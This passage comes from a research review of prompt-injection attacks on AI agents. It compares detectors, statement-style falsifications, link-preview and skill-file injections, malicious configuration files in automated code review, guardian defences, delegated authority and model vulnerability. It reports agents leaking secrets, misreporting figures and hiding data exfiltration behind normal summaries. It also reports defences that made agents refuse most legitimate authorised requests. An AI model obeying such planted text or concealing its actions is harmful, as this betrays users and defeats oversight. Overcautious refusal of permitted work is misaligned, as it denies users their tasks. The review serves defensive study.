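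Rahman and Kim also used GPT-4o-mini as a separate detector, asking it only whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged the poisoned page in all 80 checks across the eight variants and raised no false alarms on clean pages. As an agent, the same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials on those variants.

So GPT-4o-mini could detect the planted requests when that was its only task. While summarising, it either failed to detect them or detected them and didn't act on it. A company could therefore get some protection by calling its agent's model a second time, separately, to check the text for planted requests.

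The detector's advantage could come from its different task or from the description it was given of what to look for. The leaks stopped when the broad policy gave a similar description to GPT-4o, an acting model, which suggests that the description accounts for at least part of the advantage. Testing a detector with a general prompt that asked only whether a page contained an injection would have helped to separate the effects of task and description. Rahman and Kim treated the 100% as an upper bound because they had tailored the prompt to the attack. Genuine invoices, which are full of legitimate instructions, would also be a much harder test for false alarms than their clean pages.

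General-purpose detectors can do far worse. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails without any override phrases. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. One email included a claim that the user's email assistant already had permission to act, for instance under a company policy. The other contained a similar request with no claim of authority. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart, where 0.5 is chance.

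The filters received only the email, so they could not check whether a claim of permission was true. A filter could have scored well only by treating every such claim as suspicious, which would also have blocked emails with genuine permission.

Rahman and Kim's detector did not need any information about the user to find the attack, because in their experiment any instruction on the page to transmit the secret was illegitimate.

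### Statements in place of commands

The reworded pages in *The Framing Gap* still called for an action. An attacker can also plant a false statement and let the agent draw the conclusion. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison of commands and statements within a larger test of personal agents. Its 120 scenarios put attacks in workspace instruction files, emails and web pages, and the agents worked through conversations of up to 64 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the five models, carried out the harmful action in 40% of scenarios overall and in 20% of those where the attack was on a web page.

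The comparison involved three web attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in a scenario about managing a company's servers. All three used the same kind of compliance dashboard with the same styling. Two contained a command to update a record. In one, the agent checked four other sources, found nothing to support the alert and left the record alone. In the other, it called the text a prompt injection attack and gave five reasons, but Wei and colleagues scored the result as a partial compromise because the warning quoted the attacker's value.

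The third page contained a statement that two technical identifiers did not match. The agent copied this false finding without objection into a report for a vice-president, presenting it as a serious obstacle. Wei and colleagues concluded that statements bypassed the defences that commands triggered in the model. They pointed out that an agent handling an incident is supposed to report discrepancies, so this agent caused the harm just by doing its job.

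Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in more than grammar. Following the commands meant changing a company record, while the statement only had to be repeated in a report. An agent could reasonably be more careful about editing a database than about passing on an alert, however the page was phrased. To isolate the effect of phrasing, Wei and colleagues would have needed to compare a command and a statement that led to the same action.

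Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, came closer to this in a much larger test. They built 90 cases in which an agent handled office work, maintained a software project or settled disputes between buyers and sellers. In one, the platform's order record entitled a buyer to a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wanted $1,074.99. The attack text sat in the evidence the buyer had submitted, which the agent had to read. In each case, Zhang and colleagues kept the harmful outcome the same and argued for it in up to six ways. An attack might state the goal of paying the larger sum, cite a refund rule that didn't exist, or claim that the platform had already authorised the payment.

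A lie on an invoice can also fool a human clerk, so it is not obvious that a false statement counts as an injection. Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. A buyer is the proper source for their own reason for wanting a refund, so a lie about the reason is ordinary misinformation. But the platform's records determine how much can be refunded, so planted text from the buyer that tries to change the amount is an injection. In every case, the user's request fixed the right answer or told the agent which record or procedure to rely on, so the agent could resolve a conflict with the planted text.

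Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, were tested on 1,343 of these attacks. The table gives average attack success rates with no defence and with the DRIFT defence's isolator, which uses a language model to find and delete suspicious passages before the agent reads them.

| What the planted text tries to change | No defence | With DRIFT's isolator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
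| The rule it applies | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences it expects | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The options it believes it has | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Its interpretation of a figure or record | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts it believes | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, false facts did better than stated goals, but only by 3.6 percentage points. On Sonnet 4.5 the gap was wider, at 13.8% against 7.6%. Attacks that misrepresented consequences or reinterpreted a figure did slightly worse than stated goals, so nothing here supports a general rule that statements get through and commands don't. (The categories also don't match the grammar exactly, because an attacker can phrase a goal as a statement or a false interpretation as a command.)

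With the isolator, the difference was much larger, and attacks that misstated facts succeeded five times as often as those that stated a goal. On the two models Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, the isolator completely removed 78–85% of the attacks that stated a goal but only 26–34% of those that misstated facts or reinterpreted a figure. Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar bias when it resisted attacks on its own, explicitly identifying manipulation in 69% of the goal attacks and less often in the other kinds. In these cases, the form of an attack modestly affected whether an undefended agent complied, but strongly affected whether a model recognised the attack.

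### Instructions in link previews

An agent may also read planted text that its user never asked it to open. Many assistants automatically fetch the title, description and opening text of any web page the user mentions. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, planted instructions in this material and tested an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages.

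Lan and colleagues call this implicit prompt injection because the text reaches the model automatically, whereas this report uses "implicit" to describe the wording. The planted text was an explicit command to send the data, presented as a routine system requirement that the agent had to meet before it could answer. Lan and colleagues did not test the same command without presenting it as a requirement, so their results cannot show how much that framing helped.

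In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent leaked the data through a tool call and then gave an ordinary summary as its final reply, with no sign of the leak. A user who checked only the replies might not notice these attacks.

Warnings in the prompt gave limited protection. Without a defence, a simple version of the attack succeeded in all 30 runs. An instruction never to obey web content reduced success to 66.7%. Tags marking the page as untrusted data made no difference alone, but combining them with the instruction reduced success to 56.7%. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view in the model's input, the system prompt was minimal, and they did not test a larger model.

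### Why authority sometimes works better

Rashidi's May 2026 study seems to point the other way. Rashidi placed injections in the first tool result read by a GPT-4o-mini agent and compared four wordings across the same 20 scenarios. Wordings that claimed authority or urgency succeeded in 12 scenarios (60%), compared with 5 (25%) for neutral wordings. Wordings that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15, and those that presented the action as helpful to the user succeeded in 11.

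The gap of 35 percentage points between authority and neutral wording is large but uncertain. Its p-value was 0.054, so if the wording made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up by chance about one time in 20. Rashidi calculated that a study would need about 28 scenarios per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Even if the gap is real, it does not contradict *The Framing Gap*, because Rashidi's neutral wording was an undisguised command to send the data to an extra recipient, with no reason given. Rahman and Kim would have counted it among their overt attacks. Rashidi's helpful wording, which presented the extra recipient as part of a complete answer, was the closest to a routine step, and it worked almost as well as the claim of authority. Rashidi names two further styles that the study left out. One refers to what the agent has just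 read and presents the request as the next step, and the other looks like structured data. Both are much more like the pages that defeated GPT-4o. Rashidi's result therefore suggests that a command works better with a reason, and a routine procedure is one possible reason.

The two studies' results differ for GPT-4o-mini. Authority wording succeeded in 60% of Rashidi's scenarios, but a direct order and a claim that a newer policy applied both had a 0% success rate in Rahman and Kim's experiment. A likely cause is the kind of information the attacker wanted. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, it was a value that the agent's instructions identified as confidential. In most of Rashidi's scenarios, it was calendar entries, emails or documents that the agent had just fetched for the user, which are often legitimate to share.

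Authority claims also seem to matter less when the request looks like normal business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their paired emails to an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose user had asked only for a summary. The agent sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. The difference is small, but it is estimated fairly precisely because each group had thousands of emails.

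How closely the harmful action relates to what the agent is already doing may explain these results. An agent asked for a summary has no reason to send data anywhere unless something on the page prompts it to, and a technical pretext alone may not be enough. That might be why GPT-4o sent nothing in response to Rahman and Kim's new pages. In the refund dispute, by contrast, the agent was already going to settle on a figure, so a false statement only had to change the amount. Rashidi similarly noticed that in the scenarios where no injection worked, the attacker's action had little to do with the user's task.

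This remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the wording and the distance from the task independently. If it is right, the clerk's agent is most vulnerable to false statements about payments it is already making. An invoice that lists the wrong bank account can misdirect money without containing a command, because the clerk has already asked the agent to pay it.

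## Injections in tool documentation and other text that agents are meant to follow

The clerk's agent should act on only a few details in an invoice, such as the account number and the due date. Other files that agents read consist almost entirely of instructions, because people write them to direct agents. Suppose the company installs an add-on with procedures for editing supplier spreadsheets, including an instruction to copy each finished file to a backup server. The agent has as much reason to follow that instruction as any other in the add-on.

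Such an add-on, which developers call a skill, is a folder with a main instruction document, the skill file, and sometimes scripts. The agent receives a short description of every installed skill at the start and opens the full file when a task seems to need it. Coding agents also read configuration files, which hold a project's standing instructions for agents, and READMEs, which introduce software projects and usually include installation steps. Nearly every agent also depends on tool descriptions, which cover when to call a tool and what details to supply.

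Tool documentation and skill files contain instructions that agents are meant to follow, so a filter that flagged any text containing an instruction would flag all of them. Training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, as StruQ does, doesn't help much either. If the developer puts a skill file in the untrusted section, the agent can't use it, and if the developer puts it in the trusted section, the agent follows the malicious instructions along with the legitimate ones. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Skill-Inject* that defences built on separating instructions from data do not suit skill files, where a defence must determine whether any of the instructions are malicious.

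Some defences instead check whether outside text caused the agent's action. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that legitimate evidence also changes an agent's behaviour. According to *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), in tasks that rely heavily on outside content, a harmless action can take all its details from untrusted text and so look just like an injected one.

### The same instruction from a different author

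Schmotz and colleagues planted a line in a presentation-editing skill that told the agent to send a copy of every edited document to a "central server". A company's IT department might write the same line for a good reason. Whether it is a backup procedure or a theft depends on who wrote it, who controls the server and what the company allows, none of which appears in the line. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection partly by the source's lack of legitimate authority to direct the system. Under that definition, the same sentence can be an injection when it comes from one source but not when it comes from another.

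Schmotz and colleagues tested whether agents respond to this difference by writing two policies for each of their context-dependent injections, one authorising the planted action and one prohibiting it. On average, three models carried out the action in 46.8% of cases with no policy, 43.1% with authorisation and 26.1% with a prohibition. A perfect agent would carry it out in 100% of authorised cases and 0% of prohibited ones. Authorisation raised the rate for some models but lowered it for others, including some Claude models.

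The policies in the system prompt gave the agents the information they needed, but the agents often failed to use it. Language models that screened the skills for safety had a similar problem. They approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and rejected most injected ones, but most of the models still rejected injected skills when a policy authorised the planted step. An ordinary test that only compares clean skills with injected ones would have missed this.

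The same experiments give some indirect evidence about tool documentation. A skill's short description resembles a tool description, since the agent loads it before starting any task. When the attacker controlled one sentence of the description as well as a line in the skill file, the share of prohibited actions that agents carried out rose from 26.1% to 43.7%. Schmotz and colleagues give a slightly smaller increase elsewhere in the paper. Agents may have treated the description as part of the skill's normal purpose.

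### Configuration files in automated code review

Authorship matters most directly in automated code review. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, and some projects have an agent review each one automatically. The agent's software fetches the proposed version of the project, including any configuration file the contributor has added or edited, and loads that file as though the project's owner had written it. A stranger can therefore give standing instructions to the agent reviewing their code.

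Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, ran attacks of this kind in real GitHub workflows, using temporary projects of their own. One configuration-file attack tried to make the agent reveal an access credential. The other told the agent to leave one type of security check to another team, while the pull request under review introduced a flaw of that type. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but reported only other problems when it was present. A project owner could sensibly give the same instruction, because large projects often divide up their reviews.

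They also put the same requests in the pull request's description, which the agent receives as ordinary input. At least one configuration-file attack worked on seven of the nine models they tested. In 10 of 14 comparisons on those seven models, the attack worked in the configuration file but failed in the description. They then tried ten paraphrases of each attack in each place on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase worked in the configuration file and none worked in the description. This is a modest test, with only one run per paraphrase, but the result contrasts sharply with Rahman and Kim's web pages, where a paraphrase could take the success rate from 100% to 0%. Wording hardly mattered in the configuration file, to which the agent's software had already given the owner's authority.

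Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the software has loaded a stranger's file in this way, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote. GitHub records who submitted the file, but the software does not use that record when loading the file. One countermeasure uses the record to refuse automated review to anyone outside a trusted list. It stopped all nine pull-request attacks in their test, but it also turns away honest outsiders and would not stop a malicious file that the project had already accepted.

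The newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks. Both attacks succeeded against the older Claude and GPT models in the study, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested. These results come from two attacks per model with five runs each, and Isbarov and colleagues calculate that a model with no failures in five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 43%. They also warned the providers before publishing, so the products may have changed since.

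It is unclear why the two models resisted. They might have treated the instructions as suspicious, or they might give less weight to configuration files. Giving those files less weight would be a fault if the owner really had assigned the checks to another team, but the study's harmless review tasks did not include such a case.

### Badly learned boundaries and missing information

A defence can fail on text like this because it learned a poor decision boundary, even though its input contained enough information to tell the attack from normal content. Better training data could fix that. A defence can also fail because its input lacks that information, in which case more examples of the same kind of input won't help.

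Many malicious skills do contain evidence that a detector can use. For example, a skill for editing documents that also collects passwords is suspicious whoever wrote it. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled skills that caught 95.6% of the malicious ones, while a set of fixed rules caught 10.5%. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) report that their scanner, using its best model, found every injection in its test set, though another part of the same system had written those injections.

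In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test of a Llama 3.3 agent, the input also contained the deciding fact, which was whether the user had allowed replies. As described earlier, the agent sent replies to about half of the emails when the user had asked only for a summary. When the request allowed replies, it correctly sent them over 97% of the time. A better-trained model could in principle have told the two requests apart. SecAlign training instead made unauthorised replies more common. The SecAlign version sent them in response to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of those that did not.

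Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof of what happens when the deciding fact is missing. Applied to the backup line, it compares two situations. In one, the IT department wrote the line and wants the copies. In the other, an attacker wrote it. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same things in both, including the conversation so far and the results of any checks it can run. It must then follow the line with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly refuses the IT department with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly obeys the attacker with probability *p*, so

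(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1.

Training can change *p* but not the sum of the two error rates. An agent that obeys the attacker 5% of the time will refuse the IT department 95% of the time. The only way to lower both error rates is to give the agent information that differs between the two situations, such as a verified signature, an entry in the company's own records or an answer from the user.

The proof assumes that two such situations exist, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not show that they always will. Whether they do depends on what the agent can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This seems plausible, but they did not measure it.

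Attackers can try to create such a pair by forging the missing fact. In another of their experiments, an automated attacker revised emails until Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply that its user had not authorised. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, whereas the unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67%. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user. A statement of authorship inside the text is therefore poor evidence of who wrote it, because an attacker can write one too.

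Most real failures probably involve both problems to some degree. Some README attacks, for example, still succeed after training on more varied attacks, as a later section describes, but that alone does not show that the information needed to identify them was missing.

### Screening skill files before the agent reads them

In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (June 2026), Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues tested defences for agents that work through a computer's command line. They paired 48 context-dependent injections from *Skill-Inject* with ordinary tasks to make 139 test cases.

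Two of the defences were policies in the system prompt. The first was a general list of 48 security rules. The second banned the exact action the attacker wanted, which a real defender could not know in advance. The other two used a "guardian", a second language model that removes suspicious instructions from skill files. One version rewrote every file before the agent started work, and the other gave the agent cleaned-up content on request. The table shows attack success rates. Fujinuma and colleagues tested the policies only on Sonnet.

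| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 52.5% | 12.2% |
| General policy | 26.6% | – | – |
| Policy naming the attack | 23.0% | – | – |
| Guardian answering requests | 12.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Guardian rewriting in advance | 7.2% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

Sonnet carried out the planted action in 23.0% of cases even when its system prompt prohibited that action by name. The guardians did much better, with little disruption to ordinary work. With a guardian, Sonnet completed slightly more of its tasks than without one, while the other two models completed four to seven percentage points fewer.

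The guardian that rewrote files in advance still left 17.6% of the injections in place, reproducing them as genuine documentation. Fujinuma and colleagues found that these injections were phrased as plausible operating steps. They attribute the failures to the guardian processing each file without access to the user's task, which left it unable to determine whether uploading to a backup server was a real requirement. Access to the task would help with some of these injections, but a request to change a slide's title would not show whether the company had approved the server.

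The study also can't show how well a guardian handles approved instructions, because its main experiments counted every planted action as an attack and included no case in which the company had authorised the action. Deleting every mention of a backup server would not have lowered a guardian's score.

Fujinuma and colleagues next presented the same malicious requests in other ways, such as by translating the whole skill file or making the request look like a configuration setting. They used 43 cases that an automated search had already found vulnerable, so the rates are not comparable with those in the table. Without a guardian, the original wording succeeded in 55.8% of cases, and at least one version succeeded in 81.4%. The corresponding rates were 9.3% and 39.5% with the guardian that rewrote files in advance, and 9.3% and 18.6% with the guardian that answered the agent's requests.

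Part of each increase comes from giving the attacker more attempts. But the automated search ran against an agent without a guardian, so an adaptive attacker who could test against the guardian might do even better. How often a model recognises a skill-file injection also varies with the template, as the next section describes.

### Malicious requests and their legitimate counterparts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested defences on authorised requests as well as attacks, which is more informative than testing on attacks alone. They used coding agents that received messages from a service under another developer's control, and paired each malicious request with a legitimate one that called for the same or a closely related kind of action. They compared a general warning that such messages might be unsafe with an explicit policy restricting several kinds of sensitive action.

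| Model and defence | Malicious requests carried out | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, explicit policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, explicit policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The explicit policy worked well against attacks on both models, but it also made GPT-5.4-mini fail about four in five legitimate requests.

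The policy stopped every attack of one type, which tried to keep the agent repeating a task far longer than necessary, on both models. It blocked none of the legitimate counterparts, presumably because excessive repetition is easy to recognise from the request itself. When requests involved credentials, network access or file permissions, the policy often blocked both the attack and its legitimate counterpart. Fu and colleagues suggest that rules about types of action may not be enough when the same action can be harmless or malicious depending on its source. However, the paired requests were not word-for-word identical, so a more precise policy might have distinguished between some of them.

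### When the user tells the agent to follow the file

The clerk might ask the agent to "complete the steps in the supplier's onboarding document". This is delegated authority, where the user's own request tells the agent to follow instructions in outside content. The clerk would not want the agent to send out the supplier list, for example, but the request does not state such limits. The agent would fail the task if it refused every instruction in the document, but if it followed them all, anyone who could edit the document could control what it does.

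*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise, as well as whether a filter can block the text. With delegated authority, the user has deliberately granted some of that authority, and it is hard to work out how much.

Examples of what the user normally accepts can help agents refuse out-of-scope requests. In a further test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, the user first let an agent handle one kind of request from a particular sender, and the sender later asked for something outside that scope. With no earlier exchanges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten ordinary requests from the same sender, the rates fell to 7.0% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out over 90% of in-scope requests. An attacker who could shape those early exchanges might use them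 to widen what the agent accepts. Delegated cases can also persist when researchers steer a model's internal activations, as a later section describes.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much delegation matters when the attacker adapts. They extended AgentDojo and a related benchmark with a language model that rewrites injections. This model has no access to the agent's internals or the defence's identity, and its only feedback is how many times each version succeeded. In the main experiments, it had just six rounds of revision per attack. The researchers tested ten defences on five models, using AgentDojo's strongest fixed template for comparison.

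Tests with the fixed template made some defences look much more effective than they were. When GPT-4o-mini ran the agent, PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, stopped every fixed-template attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to remove injections, attack success rose from 12.6% with the fixed template to 33.4% with adaptive attacks.

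Ma and colleagues then sorted the user tasks by how much each request left to outside content. Some requests specified the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one stated in the request. Others named the action but left details to a file, such as a request to pay a bill. In the third group, which they call "action-open", the user delegated the choice of action to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

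With no defence, the fixed template succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Filters appeared to remove most of this difference until the attacker adapted. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of cases where the request gave every detail. Ma and colleagues explain that when a user lets the agent choose the action, an injection can look like another item on the list instead of an instruction to the agent.

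The size of this effect is uncertain. The action-open rates quoted here are whole multiples of 1/24, so the category may contain as few as 24 cases. Ma and colleagues also sorted existing tasks by level of detail instead of rewriting the same task at three levels, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as which application the agent uses.

Three defences that limit the agent's actions kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. On many action-open tasks, two of them allowed the agent only to read information, so a planted request to send or change something could not succeed, whatever its wording. This limit would also block a genuine item on the to-do list that required a change.

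The results also varied between models. The adaptive attacks beat the PIGuard filter in 28.0% of cases when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but in only 4.6% when it protected Gemini 2.5 Flash.

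## How much the result depends on the underlying model

This sixfold gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could have several causes. GPT-4o-mini may follow more injections of every kind. Or the two models may be vulnerable to different wordings, in which case another set of attacks could reverse their order. The filter may also stop more of the attacks that would have worked on Gemini than of those that would have worked on GPT-4o-mini.

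If some models resist injections generally, the clerk's company can reduce its risk just by choosing one of them. If models fail on different wordings, the company can't rely on a ranking of models based on attacks unlike the ones its invoices might contain. If a defence protects some models better than others, the company has to test the defence on the model it uses.

### Differences in overall vulnerability

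*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents on 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug, deploying a service or organising files. The researchers wrote 56 attacks and planted them in material the agents would read as they worked, including file contents, configuration files and terminal output. The attacks were designed to make the agents leak credentials, loosen permissions, install untrusted packages or do similar damage. The study covers 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no defence.

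GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did. Separately, a program checked for concrete traces of the attack, such as an altered file. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of undefended runs according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the program. The table shows ten of the 19 models.

| Model | Success, by judge | Success, by traces | Tasks completed with no attack |
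|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |

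Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lowest figure, Sonnet 4.6's 3.2%, to a spending cap that cut its runs short, and they warn against reading it as robustness.

Some of the other rankings depend on the scoring method. GPT-5.4 looks safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo according to the judge and much less safe according to the traces. The traces sometimes show a compromise that didn't happen, because the agent's own task called for the same command as the injection. The judge misses real compromises. In a sample that deliberately included many hard cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human reviewers thought the agent had complied. The choice of judge matters less, since three judges from different companies ranked the models in nearly the same order.

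The models were also not all tested on the same cases. The number of undefended runs per model ranges from 94 to 1,977, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 41.9% comes from 599 runs. The mix of cases can affect a model's rate, because average attack success ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task, a spread at least as wide as the one between models. In a smaller comparison, with 200 cases per model drawn from the same 20 attacks, the judge's rates were 55.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 46.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 32.7% for Gemma 3 12B, 27.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Gemma and Qwen are in the opposite order in the full results, but the large gaps remain. The results therefore support the conclusion that models differ widely in how often they follow these attacks, but they are not reliable enough to rank two models a few points apart.

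GPT-5's failures closely resemble the example of the processing note on the clerk's invoice. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

### A low average with one bad category

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found that attack success rates varied even more between models on work closer to the clerk's. They asked five models to turn industrial documents, such as supplier quotes, inspection notes and shipping manifests, into structured records. Attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5 7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% on Mistral 7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5.

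The 10.7% is an average over five types of attack. Sonnet 5 obeyed 45% of the instructions to replace correct information with false information, but only 5% of those to leave something out, 2% of those to leak information and 1% of those to break the required format. It obeyed none of the overrides, so a test that used only override phrases would have found no failures.

Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it resembles an ordinary correction. The attacker claims only that a value is wrong and needs changing, without telling the model to abandon its instructions. GPT-4o followed 30% of overrides and every falsification. It was much more vulnerable overall than the other model, but both were weakest against falsification.

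Several details make the exact figures uncertain. The paper lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the tested models but reports results for Sonnet 5. Watson and colleagues put each type of injection both in the document and at the end of the prompt, and the rates for individual models average these indirect and direct attacks. Over all models, injections in the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time and those in the document 57.0%. They also measured success by searching the output for expected text. In one run, Sonnet warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place and repeated the number in its warning. Some of the falsifications counted as successful could likewise be warnings that quote the false value.

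The three open-weight models have only seven or eight billion parameters each. Their high rates could be due to their size, their age or their developers' training methods, and this comparison cannot separate these possible causes.

### Wordings that work on one model and not another

A model's average can also depend heavily on which templates the attacker uses. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, reanalysed 1,342 undefended runs from a public collection of skill-file attacks. The runs tested five models on malicious skill files built from six templates, all of which tried to steal data. For each run, a judge model recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent flagged the planted content as suspicious. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no runs with the sixth template.

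| Template | Runs | Flagged | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| v41 | 70 | 100% | 0% |
| v53 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| v39 | 100 | 99% | 0% |
| v54 | 20 | 45% | 0% |
| v35 | 90 | 6.7% | 87.8% |

Sonnet's overall attack success rate in this collection is 26.3% (79 of 300 runs), and all 79 successes used template v35. The rate would have been zero without v35 and 87.8% with v35 alone. Sonnet obeyed none of the v54 attacks but flagged fewer than half of them, which shows that a model can resist an attack without flagging it.

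GPT-5.4 did almost the reverse. In the three sets of runs that included both v35 and v39, it flagged 20–24% of the v35 attacks but at most about 4% of the v39 attacks, which Sonnet almost always flagged. A fixed word list applied to GPT-5.4's output showed a similar drop, so the drop was not due only to the judge's scoring. The v35 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 about half the time. When Bhatti and Vaddina let a simulated attacker choose whichever template had worked best on GPT-5.4 in other runs, it nearly always chose v39, which never worked on Sonnet, and the success rate rose to about 63%.

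Each template had its own fixed payload and the templates did not all share a scenario, so v35 may have succeeded against Sonnet because of its payload or where it appeared, rather than its wording. Some templates had only 20 runs. The judge was Sonnet 4.6, which may have scored its own behaviour leniently. The 50% and 63% figures behind the rise on GPT-5.4 come from runs with different settings. After Bhatti and Vaddina matched the settings, the benefit of choosing a template to suit the model was either 15 or 2 percentage points across all five models, depending on the weighting.

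But both models received the same payloads, so the link between template and payload cannot explain why their flagging went in opposite directions. This difference is the best evidence so far that different models have trouble with different attacks, and it fits Rahman and Kim's finding that one overt attack always worked on GPT-4o-mini and never on GPT-4o.

The collection also shows that a company can't rely much on an agent's own warnings. Two of the five models never flagged anything, and a third flagged 2 attacks in 420 runs.

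Sonnet 4.6 was also much more vulnerable to these skill files than to the attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, and Wei and colleagues had found it even more vulnerable.

### New cases for old benchmarks

Attacks unlike those in the usual benchmarks can reveal differences between models that the benchmarks hide. *The Devil is in the Context* used a language model to rewrite 40 office cases from AgentDojo so that each injection concerned the subject of the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and was meant to change the content of the agent's answer or tool call without adding a new action. An injection that lowers the total in an invoice summary, for example, has the first and third of these properties.

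Without a defence, attack success rose from 0% on the original cases to 17.5% on the new ones for GPT-5.6-Luna, from 5% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o-mini. Attacks in the new cases succeeded nearly twice as often against GPT-4o-mini as against Llama, although GPT-4o-mini had looked at least as safe on the original cases.

Each percentage comes from 40 runs in a single trial, so Llama's 5% is two successes, and even the gap between 25% and 45% could be partly due to chance. The researchers also chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted every original case, so its rate could only go up.

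The experiment changed more than the wording. Rewriting a case could also alter the attacker's goal, the user's task and the test for success. The models called tools in different formats, Llama through an adapter and GPT-4o-mini through its built-in function. The experiment is good evidence that a near-zero score on AgentDojo cases does not carry over to other kinds of attack. It is weaker evidence that the models' ranking really changes, and it cannot show that wording was the cause.

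### Whether one defence protects models equally

A filter can give two models very different attack success rates while doing the same job for both. Let *m* be the share of attacks the filter misses and *s* the share of those missed attacks that the model obeys. Then

attack success rate = *m* × *s*.

Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks. If one model follows 60% of the attacks that get through and another follows 5%, their attack success rates will be 12% and 1%. The filter blocks 80% of attacks in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the models.

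The gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the PIGuard filter could be of this kind. The filter could also explain part of it, because the adaptive attacker revised its text separately for each model and may have found wordings with different values of *m*. To show that a defence protects models unequally, researchers need to compare how much of each model's undefended risk it removes.

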